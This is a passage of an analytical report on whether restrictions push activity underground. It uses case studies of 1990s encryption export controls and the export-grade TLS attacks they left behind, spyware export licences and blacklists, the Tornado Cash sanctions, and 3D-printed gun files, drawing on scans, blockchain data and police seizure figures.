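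The export controls do not explain all of foreign companies' success. Check Point, an Israeli company, led the world market for firewalls, which filter traffic into a network, but 45% of its revenue came from the United States, where customers could buy any American product.

American companies also found legal ways around the rules. Hoffman and colleagues noted that Sun, RSA Data Security and the owners of PGP had bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, so that they could ship products from countries with looser controls. RSA had also announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. In March 1998 Netscape published the source code of its browser with the encryption removed, which made it legal to export. Within fifteen hours, according to Wolfe, a group of nine Australians and three Britons had a version with strong encryption ready to distribute.

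Nearly all of these suppliers operated in public, under their own names, and most had offices and sales staff. The nearest thing to an underground was the circulation of PGP and pirated American software, and even PGP was legal to use in most countries. But the American government still lost information when customers bought from foreign suppliers. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the reports exporters had to file on their customers were valuable to national security, and a Finnish supplier filed no such reports in Washington. Restricted activity can therefore become harder for a government to see when it moves to a reputable company abroad.

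Washington tried to close this gap by persuading other countries to adopt similar rules. A 1991 exemption for mass-market software had left governments without legal authority to require licences for such encryption. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. The agreement's effect is hard to judge, because members kept their own licensing policies and the United States gave up most of its restrictions thirteen months later.

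Nobody measured what share of business moved to foreign companies. In 1996 a National Research Council committee found that foreign companies had not yet filled the gap left by American products, which suggests the share was then well below 100%. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that existing policy would cost the American economy $35–96 billion by 2002. The government changed the policy before anyone could check the forecast, which also included guesses about economy-wide growth.

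### Whether the controls delayed ordinary use

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, conceded at the same hearing that a determined terrorist could find ways around the policy. He hoped that the ordinary products on the market would be acceptable to police and intelligence agencies, and that many of the people those agencies were interested in would use them. McNamara said that much of the world's communication was still unencrypted and that foreign products were often less widely used than people claimed.

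The National Research Council's committee largely agreed, concluding that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". American companies accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, the controls had clearly limited their sales of encryption abroad, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, published in January 1996, had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. It also found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving security in their mass-market products, and that customers who could not judge the strength of encryption sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that looked weaker.

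This is a more favourable verdict than the lists suggest, and it fits the findings on piracy, where most people use the software they already have. From the 1992 agreement to the 2000 rules, a foreign official who wrote letters in an American word processor got the encryption that came with it, usually with keys of 40 or 56 bits.

The evidence on criminals is anecdotal, and neither side had numbers. James Robinson, an assistant attorney general, told the Senate that investigators had met sophisticated encryption in a multinational child pornography ring and in several major hacking cases. In 1996 the British authorities had seized encrypted files about possible targets from a Northern Irish terrorist group and had decrypted them only with considerable effort. Robinson added that encryption was far from universal. A few committed offenders seem to have had good encryption, while most did not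 bother.

It is unclear how much of this restraint the controls caused. The committee pointed out that Americans, who could legally buy any encryption they wanted, did not use it much either. It thought that the controls and a general indifference to security had probably both played a part.

Later history supports the first explanation. Mozilla's figures show that Firefox users did not load half of their pages over encrypted connections until about the beginning of 2017. If the controls had been the main obstacle, web encryption should have become normal soon after 2000. The controls probably affected the strength of encryption more than whether people used it at all.

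### Weaker products for Americans

The United States is an imperfect comparison, because the controls also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Software companies earned about half their revenue abroad and did not want to sell and support two versions of each product, so many sold the exportable version at home too.

Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in American shops that could use 128-bit keys, but the version anyone could download had to meet the export limit. Far more Americans used the download because it was much more convenient. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the committee expected that many would not.

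Small companies were especially hurt because they could not predict what the government would approve. Licensing officials did not have to explain a refusal, and some of their reasons were classified. One company told the committee that it had removed every encryption feature from a product, even the user identity checks that the rules allowed. Another had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, though officials had assured it that approval was a formality.

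The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told the committee that the controls had quite possibly held back the spread and sales of encryption inside the United States. Any such effect helped the FBI, which worried about criminals using encryption, but hurt companies protecting trade secrets and customers sending credit card numbers.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015 and 2016

When a browser connects to a secure website, they first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s programmers added deliberately weak methods so that exportable software could connect. One condition for easy export was a 512-bit limit on the public key, which protects the exchange of the secret key. Public keys need to be much longer than secret keys because attackers can break them by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every value. After 2000 companies had no reason to keep the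 weak methods, but many servers still accepted them.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works in a few steps:

1. An attacker with control of part of the network, such as a wireless access point, intercepts a browser's first message and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. A server that still supports the old method replies with a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
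4. The attacker works out the secret part of the server's key and can then read or change the traffic.

Web servers usually made one export-grade key when they started and used it until someone restarted them, so breaking a single key could expose many visitors. Breaking the key of the NSA's own website cost about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, found that the websites of the White House and the tax authority, and the FBI's site for reporting crimes, were also vulnerable.

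Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned public internet addresses every day to see which secure web servers accepted the export-grade keys. They counted both the total and the number with certificates (digital proofs of identity) that browsers trust, which excludes many test machines and home devices. Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of exchanging keys. Logjam exploits a flaw in the protocol, so even a browser without programming errors was at risk. After a week of preparation for one set of 512-bit numbers, which 82% of the vulnerable servers used, they could break any connection using that set in about a minute.

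In March 2016 Nimrod Aviram and other researchers announced DROWN, an attack that exploits SSLv2, an obsolete security protocol from the 1990s, and its 40-bit export-grade encryption. If a server still accepted SSLv2, an attacker could use it to break modern connections that relied on the same key, even when the visitor's software was up to date.

| Attack | What the researchers scanned | Share vulnerable when announced | A week later |
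|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Web servers with trusted certificates | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| FREAK | All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| FREAK | The million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| Logjam | The million most popular domains | 8.4% | – |
| DROWN | All secure web servers | About 33% | – |

Mail servers were no better, with 14.8% of those that pass encrypted mail between providers vulnerable to Logjam, according to Softpedia's *TLS Protocol Flawed HTTPS Connections Susceptible to FREAK Like Attack*. A separate FREAK scan by Royal Holloway, University of London, gave results fairly close to those of the first. Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys* reported that the Royal Holloway researchers put the vulnerable share at under 10% a week after the announcement, down from about 26%.

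These shares are for servers that an attacker could have exploited. Nobody knows how many people, if any, lost data this way. An attacker had to intercept the victim's traffic, and FREAK also required a browser with the programming error, which affected versions of Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome.

The weak methods existed because of the export rules, but they were still dangerous fifteen years later because of programmers' mistakes and administrators' neglect. SSLv2 had other serious flaws and would have been unsafe even without the export limit. The old methods had stayed on servers because nobody had a reason to look for them. Most operators of trusted web servers removed the FREAK weakness within a week of hearing about it, which suggests that few visitors still needed those methods.

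This harm fell on people the controls were never meant to affect, including American citizens and the NSA. Encrypting a file with PGP before sending it would have protected its contents from all three attacks.

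## Company and transaction records: spyware licences and the Tornado Cash sanctions

The surveys of encryption products counted what was on sale but could not show who bought it. Two later restrictions can be studied more closely because the activities they cover leave records. Makers of commercial spyware register companies, apply for export licences and raise money from investors. Tornado Cash, a program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, runs on a ledger that anyone can read. Governments restricted spyware through the companies that sell it, but nobody sells or operates Tornado Cash, so the US Treasury put the code itself on a sanctions list.

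### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Commercial spyware takes over a phone or computer remotely to copy messages, track location and record sound. Police and intelligence agencies buy it to follow criminals, and some governments have used it on journalists and opposition politicians. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists found that security services in Egypt and Bahrain had been dealing with European suppliers. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who had earlier coordinated export controls on encryption, added intrusion software to their control list.

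The definition of intrusion software covered software that evades a device's defences and then extracts data or changes how a program runs. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate this software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a copy sits on every victim's phone and a victim who travelled would have become an exporter. Most of the trouble came from the control on technology, which in export law includes know-how. A researcher who finds a flaw usually has to show the software's maker how an attacker could exploit it, and the same explanation would help someone develop intrusion software.

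In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department would normally have refused licences for products that exploited undisclosed flaws. Google objected that it might need tens of thousands of licences to do ordinary security work. Under American rules, explaining a flaw to a foreign colleague in a Californian office can count as an export. The department received more than 260 comments, most hostile, and reopened talks with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of information for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

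The American rule finally took effect in March 2022. It lets companies send security tools to most countries without a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tools on a system without its owner's permission. It also restricts sales to the governments of listed countries of concern. Like the South African bill that Vegter described, it is meant to separate lawful from harmful uses by the user's purpose.

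European Union countries had applied the 2013 text since the end of 2014, and their licence figures suggest that it seldom stopped a sale. In 2017 the Dutch outlet *De Correspondent* collected data from the governments that would supply it and counted 317 approvals of surveillance exports and 14 refusals, a refusal rate of about 4%. However, companies may not have applied for sales they expected a government to refuse.

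### Vendors that lost a licence or joined a blacklist

Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor, lost its general export licence in March 2016 and then needed separate approval for each sale outside the European Union. Its business declined, but a hacker had also published its emails, customer list and source code eight months before it lost the licence. The company stayed in Italy when a new owner took over in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced a new spyware program, Dante, to Memento, whose chief executive confirmed to TechCrunch that the program was theirs.

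In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the German vendor FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence and using a Bulgarian company to disguise the sale. The group was insolvent by then. If the prosecutors are right, FinFisher evaded the licensing rule by moving the paperwork to another country, and the investigation of that evasion contributed to its closure.

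The United States put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, and Candiru, a smaller Israeli vendor, on a trade blacklist in November 2021. American companies could no longer supply either firm without a licence. That month, according to the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist*, Israel cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. In 2022 NSO dismissed about 100 employees and said it would concentrate on customers in NATO countries. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp punitive damages, which the Atlantic Council put at $168 million and the judge later reduced to about $4 million. The blacklist did not bar Americans from owning NSO, and American investors bought control of it that year.

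Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, is the clearest case of a vendor moving to another country. Its founder showed a surveillance van to a *Forbes* reporter in Cyprus in 2019. After the Cypriot police opened an investigation, the business shifted to Greece, where the foreign ministry later acknowledged licensing some of its exports. Cyprus and Greece apply the same European export regulation, but each government decides whom to license.

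In March 2024 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, and with its founder. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers' servers, saw Predator's activity fall and then resume within months on new servers, with an extra layer that made it harder to tell which country a customer was in. This supports the claim that restrictions make the remaining use harder to see. However, Recorded Future and other researchers had also published details of the old servers, which gave Intellexa another reason to replace them.

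Name changes are weaker evidence that restrictions drive companies underground. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in company records that Candiru had used five names between 2014 and 2020. It adopted all five before the United States blacklisted it, so it was avoiding attention well before the restriction.

The broadest collection of company records is the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, first published in 2024, which identifies changes of name and country as regular patterns in the market. According to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025), the following year's edition covered 561 vendors, suppliers, investors and individuals in 46 countries, up from 435 in 42. The number of American investors rose from 11 to 31. A more thorough search may explain part of the growth, as with the lists of encryption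 products, but the figures give no indication that the blacklists deterred American investment in the industry.

Company registers show who owns a vendor but rarely who buys from it. Governments keep these contracts secret, and a sale may pass through a broker. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026), in *Mythical Beasts*, tried to map the roles of such intermediaries, some of whom also do legitimate security research. Without access to the contracts, nobody can calculate what share of NSO's or FinFisher's lost sales went to rivals. Registers also don't show when a government builds its own spyware after losing a supplier.

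### How Tornado Cash works

Anyone can read every payment on Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain. An address becomes easy to link to a person once that person has bought currency from an exchange, which checks its customers' identities. A Tornado Cash user breaks the link by paying a fixed amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, into a pool with other people's deposits and keeping a secret code. Later the user gives the program a cryptographic proof that they hold the code for an unclaimed deposit, without revealing which one. The program then pays the same amount to a new address. A paid intermediary called a relayer usually submits this request, because the new address has no ether to pay the network's fee.

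Tornado Cash hides the source of a withdrawal among other users' deposits. If 1,000 deposits are waiting in the pool, a withdrawal could have come from any of them, but the program hides nothing if only one is waiting. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to alter or remove the pools.

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its programs, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. The office cited North Korean hackers and said that Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. That figure can't be right if laundering means hiding criminal money, because it is roughly the total of all deposits. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, a data company's audit of every deposit on Ethereum, gives quarterly figures that add up to $7.4 billion by June 2022. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026)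 cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that about 70% of the volume was not illicit.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. A district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that the law lets the government block foreigners' property, and that code nobody can own, control or change is not property. The US Department of the Treasury (2025) notified the district court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

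### How far use fell, and whether it came back

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the most careful study, *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024). It used Ethereum's records from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare weekly averages before and after the Tornado Cash sanctions. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined fall of 72%. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three-quarters.

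In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) extended the count to two other blockchains and to June 2025. They found that the sanctions affected all three similarly, although the other two had weaker ties to American companies.

| Source | Fall in use | Money left in the pools | After the delisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownworth and colleagues | 72%, comparing averages | Above the earlier average, except in the 100-ether pool | Not covered |
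| Cristodaro and colleagues | Over 90% within a month | Fell by more than two-thirds and kept falling | No visible rebound |
| Bitquery | About 90% within two months | Fell 59% in one quarter, then rose to a record in late 2025 | Deposits up 69% in the first full month |
| Wu and Bear | 97% | Grew during the sanctions | Not measured separately |

Estimates of how far use fell differ partly because of timing. Use dropped by about 90% and then recovered to roughly a quarter of its old level, which fits the average fall of 72%. Wu and Bear's figure of 97% seems too high for the whole period. Cristodaro and colleagues say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, but their total of about 202,000 deposits over more than five years would put that average below 1,500 even if every deposit had come before the sanctions.

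Brownworth and colleagues interpreted the money left in the pools as a sign that Tornado Cash could still protect its users. But they compared it with an earlier average that includes 2020, when the pools were nearly empty, which makes the remaining balance look larger. By Bitquery's figures, the pools held 126,000 ether in mid-2023, still 41% less than just before the sanctions. The balance had been rising for three quarters by then, so Cristodaro and colleagues are probably wrong that it kept falling.

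The delisting is a second test. If the sanctions caused the fall in use, use should have risen when they ended. According to Bitquery it did, from an average of 43 deposits a day in late 2024 to 159 a day in late 2025. Use was lowest in early 2025, after the court's ruling but before the Treasury lifted the sanctions, so users seem to have cared more about the blacklist than about the judgment. Cristodaro and colleagues' data end in June 2025, when the increase was still small compared with the 2022 peak.

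By mid-2026 deposits had passed that peak, but a third fewer people were making them, and many of the casual users had not come back. The hundred largest depositors supplied 42% of the ether, up from 24% before the sanctions.

### Who stopped processing the payments

The Tornado Cash sanctions affected the people and companies between the pools' code and its users, but left the code unchanged. Brownworth and colleagues found that the closer these intermediaries were to users, the more they cooperated.

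Tornado Cash's main websites went offline almost immediately after the sanctions, and some large exchanges blocked payments involving the sanctioned addresses. Dutch police arrested one of the developers within days, so it is hard to attribute these changes to the sanctions alone. Seven of the ten biggest relayers never worked again, according to Bitquery. Ethermine, then the largest processor of Tornado Cash payments, stopped accepting them.

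After the sanctions, people who knew how could still send commands directly to the Tornado Cash pools. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counted 487 addresses that deposited funds this way or by another route between 9 August and 1 October 2022. Their deposits totalled $63 million, or about $129,000 per address.

Companies further from the user cooperated more slowly and less completely. Since September 2022, specialised companies called builders have assembled most of Ethereum's blocks, the batches in which it records payments. For a year after the sanctions, most large builders kept including Tornado Cash payments. When the district court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including them. Titan Builder, which had made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that year, then handled nearly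 all the remaining payments that Brownworth and colleagues traced to large builders.

One company that built a tenth of the blocks was enough to keep Tornado Cash working. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user relying on that company would wait about two minutes on average. Brownworth and colleagues rightly call this dependence on one company fragile, but even when the builders of the other nine-tenths refused these transactions, a determined user faced only a short delay. The two largest proposers kept accepting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions, and no group of participants tried to reject them.

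Brownworth and colleagues also found that blocks with Tornado Cash payments earned lower fees, and concluded that the companies accepting them did so on principle. But in their data, several large builders changed course as soon as a court clarified the law, so these builders may only have doubted that it applied to them.

### Where the users went

Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions across all mixers (services like Tornado Cash) on Ethereum's main network fell by 48%, which suggests that not everyone who left Tornado Cash moved to another mixer. This figure overstates the decline in mixing because some users moved to cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, which accounted for nearly half of mixing by 2025.

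*The TOP Takeover* (2026), by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for investigators, reports that mixers on all blockchains took in more than $3 billion a quarter through 2021 and roughly $1 billion for much of 2023 and 2024. Tornado Cash's share fell from about half to 16%. By a rough calculation, its intake therefore fell from around $1.5 billion a quarter to $0.16 billion. The combined intake of all other mixers also fell, from $1.5 billion to $0.84 billion, so they did not gain what Tornado Cash lost.

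But cryptocurrency prices had also collapsed, and the other mixers might have shrunk more without the sanctions. Their intake is the only available measure of the general trend, but it would also include any displaced users, so it cannot show how much of the change came from each. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that they had no unaffected mixer for comparison and that the true displacement is unknown. By 2025 total intake had climbed back to about $2.7 billion a quarter.

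The most popular substitute for Tornado Cash was Railgun, whose share of mixing on Ethereum rose from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Since May 2023, Railgun has checked deposits against lists of stolen and sanctioned funds and rejected those that match. Many lawful users therefore appear to have moved to a service that screens its users more strictly than Tornado Cash, rather than going underground.

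The remaining Tornado Cash users became harder to identify. Before the sanctions, about 14% of depositors had received their money from an exchange, which knows its customers' names, and afterwards fewer than 3% had. Wu and Bear also cite a study in which attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to mid-2025.

Criminals also had other routes. In *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026), Xing, Jin and colleagues followed the money from 20 thefts between 2019 and 2025, with losses of about $5.5 billion. They found Tornado Cash in 18 of the thefts, along with 30 previously unreported uses of bridges, services that move funds from one blockchain to another. The counts combine thefts from before and after the sanctions, so they don't show whether thieves switched routes. On 23 July 2026 one thief sent $44 million through Tornado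 Cash in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). This makes Wu and Bear's view that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers by 2025 look too strong.

A public ledger records a payment into a pool or a bridge, but not the reason for it. It also does not record cash deals or trades inside an exchange. A researcher who counts only the official pools will miss copies of the same code.

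### Sellers, and code without a seller

The evidence that restrictions reduced total use is stronger for Tornado Cash than for spyware, although a company might seem easier to restrict than code that nobody controls. Use of Tornado Cash fell by a large amount after the sanctions. Millions of people could have used a mixer, but most had no pressing need for one, and the threat of a penalty deterred many who had used one. Spyware has few casual users. Its buyers are governments, which American blacklists on vendors do not punish and which can often buy from another firm.

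The two restrictions also affect how well the remaining tools work. A mixer hides each user among the others, so deterring lawful users makes it less useful to criminals too. With 487 depositors spread over four pool sizes and several weeks, an investigator has far fewer candidates for each withdrawal. This effect weakened as large deposits accumulated in the pools.

Spyware vendors need money to keep finding or buying undisclosed flaws, because Apple and Google repair the flaws those companies discover. A vendor with fewer customers has less to spend on this. The sanctions on Intellexa had not stopped it from finding or buying new flaws by December 2025, according to a report that month by Google's security researchers. They attributed to Intellexa 15 of the roughly 70 previously unknown flaws that their team had discovered in use since 2021.

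## Download counts, seizures and prosecutions: 3D-printed gun files

Unlike Tornado Cash, which left a public record of every payment, a gun file leaves almost no trace once someone has saved a copy. A 3D printer follows a digital design to build an object from thin layers of material, usually plastic, and some designs are for guns or gun parts. Websites can count downloads and police can count the printed guns they seize, but nobody can count the people who tried to print a gun and gave up or who keep a working one at home.

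The files also have lawful users. In most American states, an adult who may own a gun may also make one for personal use. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts eleven states that generally prohibit printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them (cited in Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*).

### A pistol file and a letter from the State Department

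A website restricted gun files before any government did. After a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012, the company behind a popular site for sharing 3D-printing designs removed the gun parts. AIwire (2013) reported that the files reappeared in a library set up to host what the site had refused. The library belonged to a group led by Cody Wilson, a Texas law student who thought everyone should have access to guns. The removal moved the files from a general site, where hobbyists might come across them, to a specialist one that people had to look for.

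On 5 May 2013 the group published the first design for a complete printable gun, a plastic pistol. Three days later the State Department demanded that it remove the files for the pistol and nine other gun components. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, a law journal article, the department alleged that sharing the files publicly broke the export rules on munitions. Customs investigators had pursued much the same theory against PGP in the 1990s. In its letter, the department told the group to treat the files as controlled until it had decided whether the rules covered them, Smithsonian Magazine reported.

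Wilson took the files down at once. He told Popular Science (2013) that he was disappointed but that, after more than 100,000 downloads, "we win". By then, a foreign file-hosting service and a peer-to-peer site also had copies, and the letter was not addressed to either of them.

### Six years of lawsuits

Wilson's group sued in 2015, arguing that the demand violated its right to free speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let it publish the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would do harm only until the case ended, whereas files wrongly published would stay online for ever. The majority was right that published files tend to stay online, but this one had already been circulating for three years.

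In 2018 the government settled with Wilson. The Austin American-Statesman reported that the settlement gave him a licence for "unlimited distribution" of the files and acknowledged that any American could use them. He had planned to publish on 1 August, but moved the date up to about 27 July when opponents began suing. On 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, suspended the government's permission at the request of a group of states, so people had several days to copy the files with official approval.

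Lasnik extended his order in August. He noted that the order stopped the group from posting the files online but not from sending them privately to people in the United States. Wilson announced the next day that he would sell copies that way. In November 2019 Lasnik ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully by changing its position on the danger of the files without giving a proper reason.

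Meanwhile the Trump administration was moving most civilian guns from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's, as President Clinton had done with encryption. Commerce's January 2020 rule still required a licence to post a file online if a machine could use it directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun. Lasnik blocked the transfer for gun files in March 2020. In April 2021 an appeals court overruled him, again by two to one, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

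American publishers have needed a licence for such files since then. The rule can stop a company or a person who publishes under their own name, like Wilson, but it does little to stop an anonymous user of a foreign server.

Some US states and other countries also restrict the files. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to people without a manufacturer's licence. California lets government lawyers sue anyone who knowingly distributes them, with some exceptions, and California Insider's *California Sues Companies for Supporting Ghost Gun Manufacturing* describes one such suit against several companies and the people behind them. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists Australia, Canada, Jamaica, North Macedonia and Singapore as countries that have criminalised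 the files themselves. It also describes a European Commission proposal of February 2026 under which the maximum sentence for illegally making, acquiring, possessing or spreading such a file would be at least two years in prison.

### What 100,000 downloads measure

Wilson's group gave *Forbes* the figure of 100,000 downloads in two days, and other outlets repeated it. The group had an interest in a large number, but International Business Times thought the true figure was probably higher. It also reported that the group's site had 540,000 visitors in two days, so if both numbers are right, fewer than one visitor in five downloaded the file. TheGunMag, a gun-rights magazine, reported that Spain had the most early downloads, followed by the United States, Brazil, Germany and Britain.

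The State Department sent its letter after those two days, so the letter's publicity cannot explain the rush of downloads. Nobody published a comparable count for the weeks afterwards, when people were getting the file from services that had no reason to report their numbers. It is therefore impossible to say whether the letter reduced downloads or increased them by publicizing the file.

Downloading a gun file is also only one step toward making a gun. Bill Decker, who chairs a 3D-printing trade association, told Lieb that there were only about 30,000 3D printers in the world in 2012. If that is roughly right, most people who downloaded the pistol the following spring probably had no printer to make it with. Those who did still needed some skill, metal parts and ammunition. *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*, a tally by the trade site 3DPrint.com, records one arrest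 worldwide for 2013.

The State Department did little to keep that number low, because the file was easy to find throughout. In the piracy studies' terms, closing one outlet left many others open. The difficulty of making a gun from the file held people back, but making one has since become easier.

### Kits and printed guns in police records

Police find few printed guns, and until recently most forces counted them only as ghost guns. Unlicensed people make or assemble ghost guns without serial numbers, so nobody can trace them to a buyer. Some are printed, but many others are built from kits of nearly finished parts, which companies used to sell online without background checks.

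Governments restricted the kits more effectively than the files. A 2022 federal rule treated many kits as guns, California laws passed in 2022 and 2023 ban the sale of unfinished parts, and several cities and states sued the sellers. The leading kit maker dissolved in August 2024, according to the advocacy site Smoking Gun. The Supreme Court upheld the federal rule in March 2025.

The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) has the longest series of figures. A crime gun here is any gun police recovered because someone used it in a crime, might have done so, or possessed it illegally.

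| Year | Ghost guns among crime guns | Crime guns with serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,593 | 42,822 |
| 2020 | 5,579 | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 10,969 | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 10,194 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 8,471 | 46,978 |
| 2024 | 8,345 | 47,617 |
| 2025 | 6,940 | 46,288 |

Police seizures of ghost guns fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025, while seizures of guns with serial numbers fell by only 2%. A general drop in seizures should have reduced both by similar amounts. The new laws also made it illegal to possess almost any gun without a serial number, which should have raised the number of ghost guns seized, since illegally possessed guns count as crime guns. The fall is therefore probably real, but the laws, the lawsuits and the kit maker's closure came too close together to separate their effects.

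These figures also limit how far printing can have replaced the kits, because the ghost-gun total includes printed guns and still fell by about 4,000. If printed guns had risen from almost none to 1,000 a year, kit guns must have fallen by about 5,000, and printed guns would have made up for 20% of that drop. For printed guns to make up for half the drop, California police would have to be finding about 4,000 of them a year.

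That seems unlikely, judging by the one dataset that counts printed guns separately. In December 2025, Everytown (2025) published figures from 20 large American cities that had tracked printed guns for five years. The public radio station WUFT (2025) reports that the count rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024, about a tenfold increase from a very small base. Meanwhile, recoveries of the leading kit maker's guns fell 43% between 2022 and 2024.

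Everytown's data are limited because cities volunteered them, and a police force that was already counting printed guns in 2020 had probably noticed a problem early. The group wants tighter laws on printers, which gives it a reason to stress the percentage. But it also published the fall in kit guns, which it presented as evidence that its campaigns work.

New York City police had seized 304 ghost guns by 10 August in 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 in 2026 (Kriegstein, 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). A police spokesperson credited the overall decline to enforcement, lawsuits and laws of 2022 and 2025 that restrict shipments into the city, but said printed ghost guns were still increasing. The partial rebound in 2026 would be expected if printing were slowly making up for the loss of kits. However, the city does not publish a separate count of printed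 guns, and ghost guns were only about 6% of the guns police had seized in 2026.

Other official totals mix the two sources as well. Lieb reports that police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, with no breakdown by how people made them. The definition of a ghost gun can also shift. According to the state's lawsuit, as quoted by California Insider, police recovered 26 ghost guns in 2015 and an average of 11,000 ghost guns and auto sears (devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into an automatic one) each year from 2021 to 2025. The state's 2026 statistics give 53 ghost guns for 2015 and an average of about 9,000 a year for 2021 to 2025. The 11,000 figure matches the average for all guns without serial numbers, including antiques and factory guns with their numbers filed off.

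### Arrests and extremist cases

The most cited count of arrests, by 3DPrint.com, lists 142 worldwide in 2023, 64 in the first half of 2024 and a total of 342 since 2013. It counts people rather than guns and includes only cases that became public.

A single police operation can account for most of the arrests in a count. Canada had two arrests in 2020 and 56 in the first half of 2023, mostly from one nationwide raid. Those 56 were about two-fifths of the world's total for that record year. Britain had nine arrests in 2021, one in 2022 and ten in the first half of 2023. These swings probably reflect when police acted more than how many people were printing guns.

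Academic researchers have built smaller and more careful collections. 3Dnatives' *The 3D Printed Gun* (2024) describes a study published that year that collected 186 cases of printed guns and parts from media and police reports. The cases were concentrated in a few regions, including North America. The researchers noted that nobody was systematically recording production, seizures and criminal use around the world. A collection built from such reports will include few cases from countries where journalists and police publish little.

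The numbers for extremists are smaller still. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a professor at the Royal Military College of Canada, collected 35 incidents worldwide involving right-wing extremists, summarised in *New Study Highlights Right-Wing Extremists’ Use of 3D Printed Guns*. UNIDIR counts at least 52 incidents of "extremist engagement" with printed weapons between January 2017 and August 2025, about one every two months. "Engagement" is a loose term, and the total is not a count of attacks. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found two reported cases of jihadists trying to use 3D printing in Europe and North America in the autumn of 2025. It concluded that printed weapons were still supplementary or experimental for such groups.

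Veilleux-Lepage's work is more useful for motives than for numbers. Some of the extremists printed guns as a symbol, to sell them, or to supplement ordinary weapons. Others printed them because buying a gun legally might have alerted the police. Only that last group fits the claim that restrictions push people towards printing, and the restriction was on guns, not files.

In most of these cases, there is little evidence of how the person got the file. An arrest record shows that someone had a printed gun or the means to make one, but it seldom shows whether a government's demand or a website's rule made the file harder to find, or how many people looked for it and gave up. Studying only arrests therefore has the same limitation as studying only the thieves in the Keyring example.

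### Why printed guns became more common

The 2013 removal demand does not explain the growth well. Printers were rare at the time, and arrests stayed in single figures in most years until 2020. If the publicity had led many people to make guns, the increase should have come sooner.

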